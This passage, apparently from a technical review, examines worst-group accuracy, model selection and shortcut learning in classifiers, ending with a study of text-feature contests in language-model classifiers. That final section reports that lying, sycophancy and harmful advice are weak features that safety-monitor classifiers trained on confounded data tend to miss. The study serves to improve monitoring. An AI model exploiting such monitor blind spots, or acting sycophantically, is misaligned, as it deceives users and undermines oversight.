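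These figures are for average group accuracy and don't show which models would have been chosen by worst-group accuracy. But the same cause affects worst-group accuracy more strongly. With two images in a group, one changed answer moves the average of four groups by 12.5 points, but it can move the worst-group score by 50. That score is so coarse that five of the nine uncorrected classifiers had a worst-group validation accuracy of exactly 0%, while their worst-group test accuracies ranged from 1.0% to 12.0%.

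Suppose there are two minority groups with two validation images each. A model has to get all four right to score above 50% on its worst group. A good model that is right on 80% of each minority group does this only 41% of the time. A poor model that is right on 40% does it 2.6% of the time, but among 100 such models with independent errors, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 93%. A large search can therefore easily select a poor model over a good one.

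Real candidates are similar, so a search over 100 of them offers fewer than 100 independent chances. The number of candidates still matters. Delzer and Bender think that Group DRO and last-layer retraining suffered less from bad selection because these methods have few settings to tune.

Average group accuracy can also rise while worst-group accuracy falls. On a dataset of smiling faces with a watermark as the shortcut, Group DRO raised average group accuracy on the test set from 51.3% to 56.3%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 7.3% to 4.8%. Delzer and Bender counted this kind of change as an improvement because they considered no group more important than another, but it isn't an improvement for someone who wants to know whether the network learned to recognize a smile.

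Small validation groups don't always ruin selection. Nguyen and colleagues reproduce results for Just Train Twice with only part of the group-labelled validation data:

| Share of validation data | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| 10% | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| 5% | 76.0% | 82.2% |

At 5%, there would be about seven waterbirds on land and nine blond men. Accuracy dropped by 11 points on Waterbirds but did not drop on CelebA. The Waterbirds result was better at 10% than at 20%, which suggests that the results were partly due to chance.

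### Worst-class accuracy

If nobody has labelled the groups, a developer can still use the class labels to decide when to stop training. Yang and colleagues, who trained over 10,000 models for their benchmark, compared several such rules with an oracle that always picks the point with the best worst-group accuracy. The table shows how far the chosen models fell short of the oracle, in percentage points. CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays, MetaShift contains pictures of cats and dogs, and the last column covers six datasets.

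| Stop at the highest | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | MetaShift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | −5.0 | −0.4 | −3.2 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| Mean of the class accuracies | −4.4 | −1.3 | −3.5 | −1.7 | −2.7 |
| Overall accuracy | −18.6 | −30.9 | −13.7 | −1.9 | −15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy came within two points of the oracle on average. Yang and colleagues call it surprisingly effective and suggest that group labels may not be necessary for validation if the criterion is good.

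The rule assumes that a model which fails on a group also does badly on that group's whole class. This is plausible when one class is rare, as in CelebA, where a network that rarely predicts "blond" fails on blond women as well as blond men. Of the six datasets, Yang and colleagues classify only MetaShift as having a spurious correlation and no other imbalance. On MetaShift, choosing models by worst-class accuracy beat choosing them by overall accuracy by just 0.4 points.

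The assumption fails for models S and T from the earlier example. In each class, S scores 95% and T scores 94%, so the rule would choose S, which gets every conflicting example wrong.

Yang and colleagues' results for Just Train Twice are another reason for caution. When they ran it without group labels in training or validation, its worst-group accuracy was 71.2% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA, compared with 69.1% and 57.6% for ERM. Idrissi and colleagues, who selected models by the worst group, got 85.6% and 75.6% with the same method. They also tried 50 combinations of settings, while Yang and colleagues tried 16, so the selection rule may not explain the whole difference.

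### Worst accuracy over inferred environments

Ghaznavi and colleagues estimate the groups from the behaviour of an ordinary trained network. Their method, EVaLS (Environment-based Validation and Loss-based Sampling), divides the validation data at random into one part for retraining the last layer and another for selection. The retraining part supplies the $k$ examples with the highest loss and the $k$ with the lowest loss in each class, on the assumption that the first are mostly conflicting and the second mostly aligned. The selection part then helps to choose $k$:

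1. Use the network's predictions to split the examples into two "environments", so that the relationship between predictions and correct labels differs strongly between them.
2. Split each environment by class, which gives four environments in a two-class task.
3. Compute the accuracy in each one, and keep the retrained layer with the highest minimum.

The environments don't have to match the real groups. Suppose 60% of the waterbirds in one environment are on land, compared with 30% in the other. A model that follows the background would get 40% of the waterbirds right in the first environment and 70% in the second, while T would get 94% right in both. The minimum ranks the two models correctly, so it is good enough for choosing between them. It isn't accurate enough to report as a measure of performance, because 40% badly overstates the background model's true accuracy of 0% on waterbirds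 on land.

What the environments do need is a clearly different share of minority examples. On the datasets with spurious correlations, Ghaznavi and colleagues measured an average difference of 28.7 percentage points. They compared their selection rule with the same method selected by true group labels:

| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.4% | 47.4% | 18.7% |
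| EVaLS, selected by inferred environments | 88.4 ± 3.1% | 85.3 ± 0.4% | 82.1 ± 0.9% |
| EVaLS, selected by true groups | 89.4 ± 0.3% | 84.6 ± 1.6% | 83.5 ± 1.7% |

Doing without group labels lowered scores by at most 1.4 points, and on CelebA the inferred environments did slightly better. But the results on Waterbirds varied much more between runs, so a developer with a single run would take a bigger risk than one would expect from the averages.

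The method works only if the network has learned the shortcut strongly enough for its outputs to separate the groups. On text, the outputs mostly did not separate them. The minority share differed between environments by 0.8 points for the smaller class of CivilComments, and by 1.1 and 1.9 points for two MultiNLI classes. When the environments have almost the same mix, the worst accuracy across them measures little beyond worst-class accuracy. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore limit EVaLS to datasets with spurious correlations.

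Inferred environments can be better than real group labels when those labels cover only one of two shortcuts. In one experiment, each input joined a photograph to an image that varied in style and colour, but only style was labelled. Selecting by inferred environments gave higher accuracy on the true worst group than selecting by style groups.

Delzer and Bender also tested a method that replaces group labels with a teacher's judgement. For each image, a generator makes a slightly altered version that changes the network's answer. A teacher then decides whether the correct answer has changed too. If the network's answer changes to "smiling" only because the watermark got darker, the teacher disagrees. The method uses the share of agreements, called feedback accuracy, to decide when to stop training. It had the best average group accuracy in six of nine cases, but it also adds the altered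 images to the training data, so the result can't be credited to the stopping rule alone. The method also needs a teacher that doesn't rely on the shortcut. In the experiments, the teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, which a developer without group labels wouldn't have.

### Selecting several heads without target labels

Under complete correlation, the labelled data contain no conflicting examples to use for model selection. Daniels and colleagues therefore use a total validation loss to choose among versions of ACE, their method for training heads that disagree on some of the unlabelled data. This total is the heads' ordinary loss on held-out labelled (source) data plus their disagreement loss on held-out unlabelled (target) data. The two losses always have equal weight in the total, although the weight of the disagreement loss in ACE's training ranged from 1 to 8. If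 the total used the training weight, a developer could lower the score just by reducing that weight.

For ACE, the total loss correlated almost perfectly with test error across five datasets. The source loss alone was anti-correlated with test error, so the checkpoints that did best on the labelled data tended to do worst on the target data.

Daniels and colleagues expected the source loss to be a poor guide because a head that has learned only the spurious feature can fit the source data perfectly. This explains why a low source loss is no evidence of success, but the negative sign probably comes from a conflict between the two losses. Both heads fit the labels most easily by using the easy feature, and a head that moves to a harder feature may fit them slightly less confidently.

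The example below compares two made-up checkpoints on HappyFaces, where the captions in the labelled images always match the expressions. In the first checkpoint, both heads follow the caption and assign probability 0.99 to their answers. In the second, one head has switched to the expression, which it always identifies correctly, but it assigns probability 0.95 to its answers. The disagreement loss is calculated for a case where half of the unlabelled images are conflicting and the developer has set ACE's lower bound at that rate.

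| Checkpoint | Source loss | Disagreement loss | Total | Worst-head accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption; caption | 0.02 | 9.23 | 9.25 | 50% |
| Caption; expression | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 100% |

The source loss favours the first checkpoint and the total favours the second.

Like ACE's training, the criterion needs a lower bound on the mix rate that is no higher than the true rate. If the bound is higher, even two perfect heads have a disagreement loss greater than zero. Daniels and colleagues suggest training with a range of bounds and keeping the highest one that doesn't raise the validation loss much. This gave a strong signal on artificial datasets and a moderate one on realistic images. But they used the true mix rate and test performance to decide how much of a rise to accept, so nobody yet knows how well their cutoff would work on new data.

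The total loss is also less reliable for other methods. For DivDis and D-BAT, it tracked test error well only when the mix rate suited the method. D-BAT, whose objective rewards disagreement on every unlabelled example, did extremely poorly on the original Waterbirds when Daniels and colleagues selected by total loss, probably because it overfitted the disagreement term. They chose its checkpoints by source accuracy instead. Across the datasets with complete correlation, source loss was a good guide for D-BAT but uninformative for DivDis.

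### Why the winning score is too high

When many models are compared, the best validation score is usually partly due to luck. Suppose 50 models all have a true accuracy of 85% on waterbirds on land, their weakest group by a wide margin. With 133 validation images from this group, each observed accuracy has a standard error of 3.1 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 50 observed accuracies would be about 92% on average, even though that model is no better than the others.

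In practice, all the models are tested on the same images, which makes their errors similar and shrinks the effect. With a correlation of 0.75 between the scores, the winner's score would average about 88.5%. But searches often compare more than 50 candidates. Idrissi and colleagues trained on Waterbirds for 360 epochs with each of 50 combinations of settings, which allows up to 18,000 choices of settings and epoch.

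This bias opposes the downward bias from taking the minimum over groups, but there is no reason for the two to cancel.

A separate test set removes the upward bias. In the example, the winner was lucky only on the 133 validation images, so its expected accuracy on new images of waterbirds on land is 85% again. The developer has to make every choice before looking at the test results, including the choice of epoch, decision threshold, training method and how to match heads to features. Someone who tests 20 methods and reports the best test score has used the test set for selection, which brings the bias back.

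The drawback is that the same few minority examples have to serve more purposes. EVaLS splits the validation data in half, using one half for retraining and the other for selection, which on Waterbirds leaves about 66 waterbirds on land in each. Splitting the 13 in the more skewed version of the dataset three ways would leave about four each for retraining, selection and testing. A developer with so few would do better to fix the settings in advance, as Nguyen and colleagues did in most of their experiments, and keep all 13 for the test.

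## How the choice of groups decides the result

Worst-group accuracy depends on which features are labelled. Suppose the bird and background are labelled in a set of bird photographs, but the photo agency's stamp in the corner is not. One agency supplied most of the waterbirds and another most of the landbirds, so the stamp matches the bird in 95% of the images with a land background and 95% of those with a water background.

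A model that uses only the stamp is right 95% of the time in each of the four groups of bird and background, so its worst-group accuracy is 95%. Model T from the earlier example uses the bird and is right 94% of the time in every group, so an evaluator with only background labels would prefer the stamp model. Splitting each group by stamp gives eight groups, and in the four where stamp and bird conflict, the stamp model's accuracy is 0% while T's is still 94%.

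Labelling every feature isn't practical. Each extra two-valued feature doubles the number of groups, so a two-class task with ten such features has 2,048 groups, more than the 1,199 images in the Waterbirds validation set. The most informative groups are also the smallest. If 5% of the 133 waterbirds on land had the wrong stamp, that group would have only about seven images.

The effect is large in real data. Le and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to recognize blond hair in CelebA, then defined the groups by six different attributes in turn. They did the same for a Group DRO model trained with gender groups. These are the worst-group accuracies:

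| Groups combine hair colour with | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Beard | 42.3% | 86.0% |
| Gender | 48.5% | 86.7% |
| Heavy make-up | 79.0% | 88.9% |
| Lipstick | 79.1% | 88.3% |
| Pale skin | 87.1% | 87.4% |
| Youth | 88.2% | 85.7% |

Someone who had grouped the data by youth would have reported a worst-group accuracy of 88.2% for the ordinary classifier and seen no problem. Gender labels also helped when the groups were defined by beards, since gender and beards overlap heavily, but worst-group accuracy by youth fell by 2.5 points.

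### Two shortcuts at once

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, introduced a dataset called UrbanCars to study this problem. Each image shows a car on a background with another object beside it, and the model has to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The background is urban (an alley, for example) or rural (a forest road), and so is the object (a fire hydrant or a cow). In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the images, only one conflicts in 9.5%, and both conflict in 0.25%. The validation and test sets are balanced across all eight groups.

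On this dataset, the same classifier can get very different worst-group accuracies depending on how the groups are defined. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear classifier to image features from CLIP, a large pretrained model. Its worst-group accuracy was 68.6% with groups defined by car and background, 65.3% with car and object, and 38.7% with all three. The 68.6% is apparently the average of two of the eight groups defined by all three, one at 38.7% and the other at about 98%.

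The eight-group score usually reflects only images where both shortcuts conflict with the car, so Li and colleagues also reported how far accuracy drops when only the background conflicts and when only the object does. The table converts some of these drops into accuracies, and each row shows which shortcut labels the training method used.

| Method and labels | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict |
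|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, none | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Last-layer retraining, background | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| Last-layer retraining, object | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| Last-layer retraining, both | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues found that Group DRO relied less on the background and more on the object when it had only background labels, and the reverse when it had only object labels. They named this pattern after the game Whac-A-Mole. They tested four methods with labels for one shortcut at a time. In all eight cases, accuracy fell on images where only the unlabelled shortcut conflicted with the class, but rose on images where both shortcuts did. Cutting the groups to equal size using object labels caused the largest fall, to 32.9%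 on images where only the background conflicted.

The usual score would therefore have improved in every case. The results would look even better to an evaluator who has only background labels and a validation set in which the object still matches the car 95% of the time. To that evaluator, Group DRO with background labels would appear to raise accuracy on conflicting backgrounds from about 80% to 89%.

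### Why removing one shortcut exposes another

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a model whose features add up, like the bird and background scores of models P and Q. Suppose the car contributes +2 towards the right answer, while the background and the object each contribute +3 if they match the car and −3 if they conflict with it. These are the totals, and the model is right when the total is positive:

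| Image | Uses both shortcuts | Ignores background | Ignores both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | +8 | +5 | +2 |
| Only background conflicts | +2 | +5 | +2 |
| Only object conflicts | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Both conflict | −4 | −1 | +2 |

When only the object conflicts, the model is right at first because the background and the car together outweigh the object. Without the background, the car alone does not. Alavi proves that removing a shortcut switches a group from right to wrong exactly when the group's total is positive and no larger than that shortcut's contribution. Here the total is 2 and the background contributes 3. Removing more shortcuts can only raise the lowest total across groups, which is the car's contribution minus those of all remaining shortcuts. If the object contributed 1.5 instead of 3, the model would get every group right after removing the background alone.

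In this example, worst-group accuracy is 0% both before and after the model stops using the background, so it doesn't reflect the progress or the new failure. However, worst-group loss falls from 4.02 to 1.31 if the totals are the log-odds of the right answer.

The proof covers linear models with features that are independent within each class. In Alavi's simulations, 99.4% of 19,200 accuracy changes went in the direction the theory predicted. But when the shortcut was randomized in half the training examples, only 35% of the predicted drops occurred, so the effect of partial removal is harder to predict.

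Methods that guess the groups face a further difficulty, because networks can learn the shortcuts at different times. After one pass through UrbanCars, ERM's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the first network's mistakes, so its result depended on when that network stopped:

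| | Drop when only background conflicts | Drop when only object conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Just Train Twice, one pass | 8.1 points | 13.3 points |
| Just Train Twice, two passes | 23.3 points | 5.3 points |

### Looking for unlabelled shortcuts

Covering both shortcuts works better than covering one, but the developer has to know about both. *GRIT* (2025) describes training on pairs of UrbanCars images that differ only in background or only in object. With 256 pairs in total, worst-group accuracy was 56.7% when all the pairs differed in background, 43.8% when they all differed in object, and 71.9% with a mixture.

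Some methods use a language model to suggest shortcuts from the class names. Mertia and colleagues found that one of these, PRISM, lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 38.7% to 3.2%. A language model can suggest that trucks often appear on country roads, but the class names give no hint that the dataset's creators pasted cows next to them. Giving PRISM the true shortcuts raised accuracy only to 17.7%, so bad suggestions explain only part of the drop. Still, an evaluator who used a language model to list the groups could easily miss a correlation created by how the data were collected.

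Li and colleagues found such an accidental correlation in ImageNet. Many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and networks learned to associate it with cartons. No carton in the validation set has the watermark, so labelling that set could not have produced a group of watermarked cartons. The problem was visible only as low accuracy on cartons. A standard ResNet-50 got 48% of them right, compared with 76% of all images. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every validation image, the network's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

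A model's errors can also help an evaluator find missing groups. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes grouping images by the regions that influence the model's answer and then ranking held-out images by risk. The riskiest 20% contained much more than 20% of the errors. Those images are a good place to look for missing groups, but the evaluator still has to find out whether a shortcut caused the errors or the images are just difficult.

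### When the worst group is merely hard

The worst group may not be the one where a correlation breaks. WILDS, a collection of benchmarks for changes in data that occur in practice, scores satellite image classifiers on the region of the world where they do worst. A low score could come from a misleading shortcut, but also from too few training images of the region, unfamiliar buildings or poor image quality.

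Yang and colleagues separate spurious correlations from three other causes of poor group performance: attribute imbalance (an attribute is rare, whatever the class), class imbalance (a class is rare), and attribute values that never appear in training. They classify MultiNLI under attribute imbalance alone, although researchers routinely use it as a benchmark for spurious correlations. Their classification fits the weak link between negation and contradiction in the MultiNLI data.

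A large gain in worst-group accuracy from rebalancing does not prove that the model had relied on a spurious feature. When Yang and colleagues balanced the data for the final classifier, worst-group accuracy rose by 11.9 points on datasets with mainly class imbalance and by 8.1 points on those with mainly spurious correlations. Balancing made no difference under attribute imbalance.

A better check is to compare examples of the same class with and without the easy feature. Both of these made-up models have a worst-group accuracy of 70%, and in both the worst group is waterbirds on land:

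| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 95% | 95% |
| Landbirds on water | 94% | 72% |
| Waterbirds on water | 71% | 94% |
| Waterbirds on land | 70% | 70% |

The first model does badly on waterbirds on both backgrounds, and scores only one point lower on land than on water. The second loses 23 or 24 points whenever the background conflicts with the bird, so only the second has a serious background problem. With 133 waterbirds on each background, the one-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, so the background could still have a moderate effect on the first model.

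### Benchmarks that disagree

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun found that methods that do well on one benchmark often don't do well on others, which suggests that worst-group accuracy does not measure one general ability to resist shortcuts. Across methods, scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, a set of photographs with 60 classes and six kinds of setting, were negatively correlated. Last-layer retraining ranked first on Waterbirds and second to last on NICO++.

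That reversal is less certain than it appears. The scores come from Yang and colleagues, and in their main comparison, where no method had group labels, last-layer retraining came first on both benchmarks. NICO++ scores are also very noisy. Two methods scored exactly 33.3% in all three runs and another scored exactly 25.0%, which suggests that the worst group contains only a few images.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

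1. Ordinary training should do noticeably worse on some groups than on others.
2. Different methods should get different worst-group scores.
3. The benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones.

The third criterion needs a measure of similarity. They use

$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

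where $X_{\text{worst}}$ and $Y_{\text{worst}}$ are the inputs and labels of the worst test group, $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is an ordinary model and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same model trained with more weight on smaller groups. Because cross-entropy loss is a negative log-probability, $K$ measures how much the reweighting reduces the loss on the worst group. A high value suggests that the spurious correlation is what makes the task hard.

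The spreads in this selection of their results are standard deviations in percentage points. A higher value in the last column means that agreement with other benchmarks falls faster as their $K$ values move apart, as the third criterion requires.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread between groups (ERM) | Spread between methods | Third criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
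| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG fails all three criteria and MultiNLI fails the third. The MultiNLI result is less certain because $K$ depends on the network. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun note that $K$ values for text models and image models aren't comparable, and most of the other benchmarks use images.

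They advise developers to calculate $K$ for their own data and choose the method that works best on the most similar valid benchmark. On six of eight datasets, this beat choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks, though on MetaShift it did 3.6 points worse. One of the six was Dollar Street, which contains photographs of household objects grouped by world region. The recommended method scored 59.3% there, against 58.7% for the alternative. $K$ was low on this dataset, and they question whether methods for spurious correlations are useful for reducing such regional gaps.

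*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* later extended the criticism to a wider class of benchmarks, those meant to test models on new kinds of data. On most of these datasets, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on the new data. Models S and T showed the opposite pattern, since S beat T on familiar data but failed when the correlation broke. The paper derives conditions under which a change in the data reveals reliance on a spurious feature, and concludes that most of the leading datasets don't meet them.

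Disagreement between benchmarks doesn't by itself prove that any of them is bad. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports a similar test of 56 AI benchmarks, in which capability benchmarks for the same concept ranked models consistently and safety benchmarks did not. The paper does not attribute this inconsistency to poor construction, since a safety concept may have several distinct parts. Robustness to shortcuts could also have several parts, given the four causes that Yang and colleagues distinguish.

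### Conflicts with other measures

Worst-group accuracy can conflict with precision, as in the earlier CelebA example, where a model correctly classified 88.9% of every group but was wrong about most of the men it called blond. Yang and colleagues found that, across many trained models, accuracy on group-balanced data rose with worst-group accuracy, while the precision of the worst class fell roughly linearly. Models that differed mainly in their decision thresholds would produce the same pattern, so the trade-off may be weak evidence of which features they learned. The trade-off still matters a great deal to a hospital choosing between diagnostic models, and Yang and colleagues recommend reporting other measures alongside worst-group accuracy.

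Improving performance on the worst group can also conflict with security. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that methods that amplify hard training examples also amplify malicious ones, and that defences that discard suspicious examples also discard minority examples.

### Groups that truly differ, and data that leave people out

A broader, causal objection is that even a perfect model can have unequal group scores. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that we should expect this when the groups have different distributions of cases.

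Suppose the best possible model diagnoses 95% of clear cases correctly and 60% of unclear ones, whichever group the patient belongs to. If 80% of cases are clear in one group and 40% in the other, its accuracy is 88% in the first and 74% in the second, even though it has no shortcut to remove. Pfohl and colleagues suggest comparing each group with the whole population, reweighted to have the same mix of cases as that group. If the population is reweighted to 40% clear cases, like the second group, the model's accuracy on it is also 74%, so the mix of cases explains the gap.

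What to control for depends on how the data arose. If the groups differ only in how common the disease is, it is enough to compare patients with the same diagnosis, as in the same-class check above. This comparison fails if the disease also looks different in the two groups. Waterbirds mostly avoids this problem because Sagawa and colleagues pasted the birds onto their backgrounds. In CelebA, blond men may differ from blond women in hair length and much else, so gender itself may not account for the whole gap.

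Controlling for too much is also a mistake. Pfohl and colleagues note that when the inputs reveal the group, controlling for the inputs accounts for any difference in performance between groups. A Waterbirds image reveals its background, so controlling for the whole image would hide the shortcut the evaluator wants to find. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that a poorly fitted model can pass a controlled comparison.

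Selection can create an apparent gap between groups or hide a real one. Suppose 40% of sick men and 40% of sick women have severe symptoms, and a model detects 95% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones. It then detects 68% of sick people in each group. If the hospital's records include every sick man but only the women with severe symptoms, the evaluation will give 68% for men and 95% for women. Men will appear to be the worst group, even though the model works equally well for both. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that nobody can detect such errors from the selected data without assumptions about who is missing.

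### What a fixed set of groups can test

These objections are strongest when an evaluator treats worst-group accuracy as a general measure of fairness or robustness. They are weaker when the evaluator chooses the groups in advance to test one stated hypothesis, such as that a classifier's predictions depend only on the background.

That hypothesis has a definite consequence. A background-only model answers "waterbird" for some share $q$ of the images on land, and this share is the same for both kinds of bird. It gets a share $q$ of the waterbirds on land right and $1-q$ of the landbirds, so

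$$\text{Acc}_{\text{worst}} \le \min(q,\,1-q) \le 50\%$$

A worst-group accuracy of 90% therefore refutes the hypothesis, apart from sampling error. Some birds may be harder to recognize than others, but that can't raise a background-only model's worst-group accuracy above 50%. The same limit applies to a model that also uses unlabelled features, provided those features are unrelated to the bird within each background. The agency stamps broke that condition, so the stamp model could reach 95%. The pasted objects in UrbanCars meet it because the test set is balanced, so even the four groups of car and background can rule out a model that ignores the car.

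A low score is harder to interpret, because a rare class, a hard region or a selected sample could each produce one. An evaluator who plans the same-class comparison beforehand can separate some of these causes without choosing the explanation after seeing the result. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, argue that the design choices in a group evaluation affect its conclusions, and that evaluators should document those choices and their reasons for them. For a shortcut test, the evaluator would record why they chose these groups, which other features they randomized, and which ones nobody checked.

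## Language-model classifiers trained without counterexamples

Waterbirds-CC excludes conflicting images by design, but someone training a text classifier may have no conflicting examples to begin with. Suppose a company wants to detect sycophancy, in which a language model goes along with a user's mistake instead of correcting it. If the user is seeking approval in every sycophantic example the company can find, and in no other example, the classifier may learn to detect approval-seeking users instead. It would then miss sycophantic replies to everyone else.

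When the training data has no counterexamples, the conflicting groups exist only in the evaluation set, so Group DRO has no conflicting examples to give extra weight to. An evaluator who writes or collects some can still compute worst-group loss. A high loss then usually means that the classifier followed the other feature where the two disagree, and no longer means that it ignored evidence in its training data.

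### Contests between pairs of features

The Redwood Research experiment with Spanish code and English prose belongs to a larger 2026 study of 37 features of text, which range from language and tone to lying and a planted emoji. For each pair of features, the researchers trained a classifier on two opposite cells of the grid and tested it on the other two:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | Training, label X | Test |
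| **English** | Test | Training, label Y |

A classifier that answers X for Spanish prose and Y for English code is classifying by language, while one that gives the opposite answers is classifying by whether the text contains code.

The 37 features form 666 pairs, and 663 of them make a workable grid. The researchers also trained on the other diagonal of each grid (for example, English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each one had the intended features. Both classes drew on the same pool of topics, so topic did not predict the label.

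There were two main kinds of classifier. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole language model until it answers X or Y correctly, while a linear probe only reads its activations. To score either kind, let $P_A$ be the probability of the answer that feature $A$ indicates and $P_B$ the probability of the answer that feature $B$ indicates. The log-odds towards $A$ are

$$z=\ln\frac{P_A}{P_B}$$

A $z$ of zero means the classifier is undecided, and a $z$ of 5 nats means odds of about 148 to 1 in favour of $A$. The study's score for a contest, $D(A,B)$, is the mean of $z$ over the two held-out cells.

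The researchers then looked for a single strength $s$ for each feature such that

$$D(A,B)\approx s_A-s_B$$

The strengths work like the Elo ratings of chess players. If language beat code by 6 nats and code beat lying by 4, language should beat lying by about 10. To test this, the researchers left out one pair at a time, refitted the strengths on the rest and predicted the winner of the missing pair. They were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. Passage length predicted the winner only 53% of the time, and topic and paragraph layout did no better than guessing.

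Both features in a left-out pair still had ratings based on dozens of other contests, so a developer can't use these figures to predict how a completely new feature would do. The ratings also depend on the training method. The rank correlation between the fine-tuning and probe strengths was only 0.63, where 1 would mean the same order.

For probes, a short calculation explains most of the pattern. Suppose feature $A$ moves a passage's activations by $+a$ or $-a$ from a common centre, and feature $B$ moves them by $+b$ or $-b$. The two training classes then centre on $a+b$ and $-a-b$, and a simple probe scores each passage by how far it lies in the direction $a+b$. For a conflicting passage at $a-b$, the score is

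$$(a-b)\cdot(a+b)=\lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert b\rVert^2$$

The classifier therefore follows the feature that moves the activations more, by a margin equal to the difference between the two features' strengths. The measured probe strengths fit this rule well. Fine-tuned models departed from it, especially with small planted marks such as a random string, which they followed more often than the marks' effect on the average activations would suggest.

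### Lying and sycophancy lose

Language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters) were among the strongest features, while lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. A safety monitor is most likely to need these weaker features, but a classifier trained on confounded examples would tend to miss them.

One contest set lying against emotional tone. A test passage in flat prose explained that an emperor had installed clockwork engines under the Atlantic to drive the tides, and the rest of it was just as false. The classifier still put the passage in the unemotional class by a margin of 5.6 nats, even though that class's training passages were all truthful. Across features, making the losing feature more intense moved fine-tuned classifiers towards it by about 3.7 nats on average and probes by about 0.2. The margin in decisive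 contests was often 10 nats or more, so the added intensity mostly changed the winner in close contests.

Some of this weakness may come from the model's small size, since detecting a lie about tides requires some information about tides. In a 27-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning gave all the safety-related features higher strengths. Harmfulness gained the most, but the others still ranked low.

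A prompt can also give a language model information that the labels don't contain. The researchers added an instruction that named one feature and asked the model to ignore every other property of the text. Fine-tuned classifiers then moved towards the named feature in the large majority of cases, and in the larger model the instruction worked even when that feature was lying. Probes barely moved, although the instruction came before the passage and could have affected its activations. A developer who can't break a correlation in the data therefore has an easy remedy for a fine-tuned classifier, though not for a probe, and it works only if the developer already knows which feature to name.

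Counterexamples helped both kinds of classifier, and their number mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers also added one whole conflicting cell, labelled by the intended feature, and tested on the fourth. This moved nearly every pair towards the intended feature, by 10 to 20 nats, and the classifier got the fourth cell right in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the intended feature was weaker than the other feature by more than about 12.7 nats, and most of the failures involved lying and similar behaviours. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a classifier that does well on three cells will also do well on the fourth.

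An automated research system ran most of the experiments the researchers designed, and they did not review its code in detail. They rate the rigour slightly below that of a mid-programme report at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but they give the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. They worry most about the generated passages. The ranking is more trustworthy than any single comparison, because much the same order appeared in four other models. The rank correlations with those models were 0.98 or higher for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning.

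### What the mean over two cells can hide

The study's score averages the two held-out cells, so a very confident result in one can offset an uncertain one in the other. The four hypothetical classifiers below were trained on Spanish code and English prose. Values are log-odds, with positive numbers favouring language, and for simplicity every passage in a cell has the same value. The last column gives the higher of the two cells' cross-entropy losses, with language as the target feature.

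| Classifier | Spanish prose | English code | Mean | Worst-cell loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 | 0.007 |
| Uneven | +9.8 | +0.2 | +5.0 | 0.60 |
| Always answers X | +6.0 | −6.0 | 0 | 6.00 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

The first two classifiers have the same high mean log-odds, but on English code the uneven one assigns a probability of only 55% to the answer that language indicates. Averaging probabilities instead of log-odds would give a strong hint of this problem, because the mean would be 77% for the uneven classifier and 99% for the even one.

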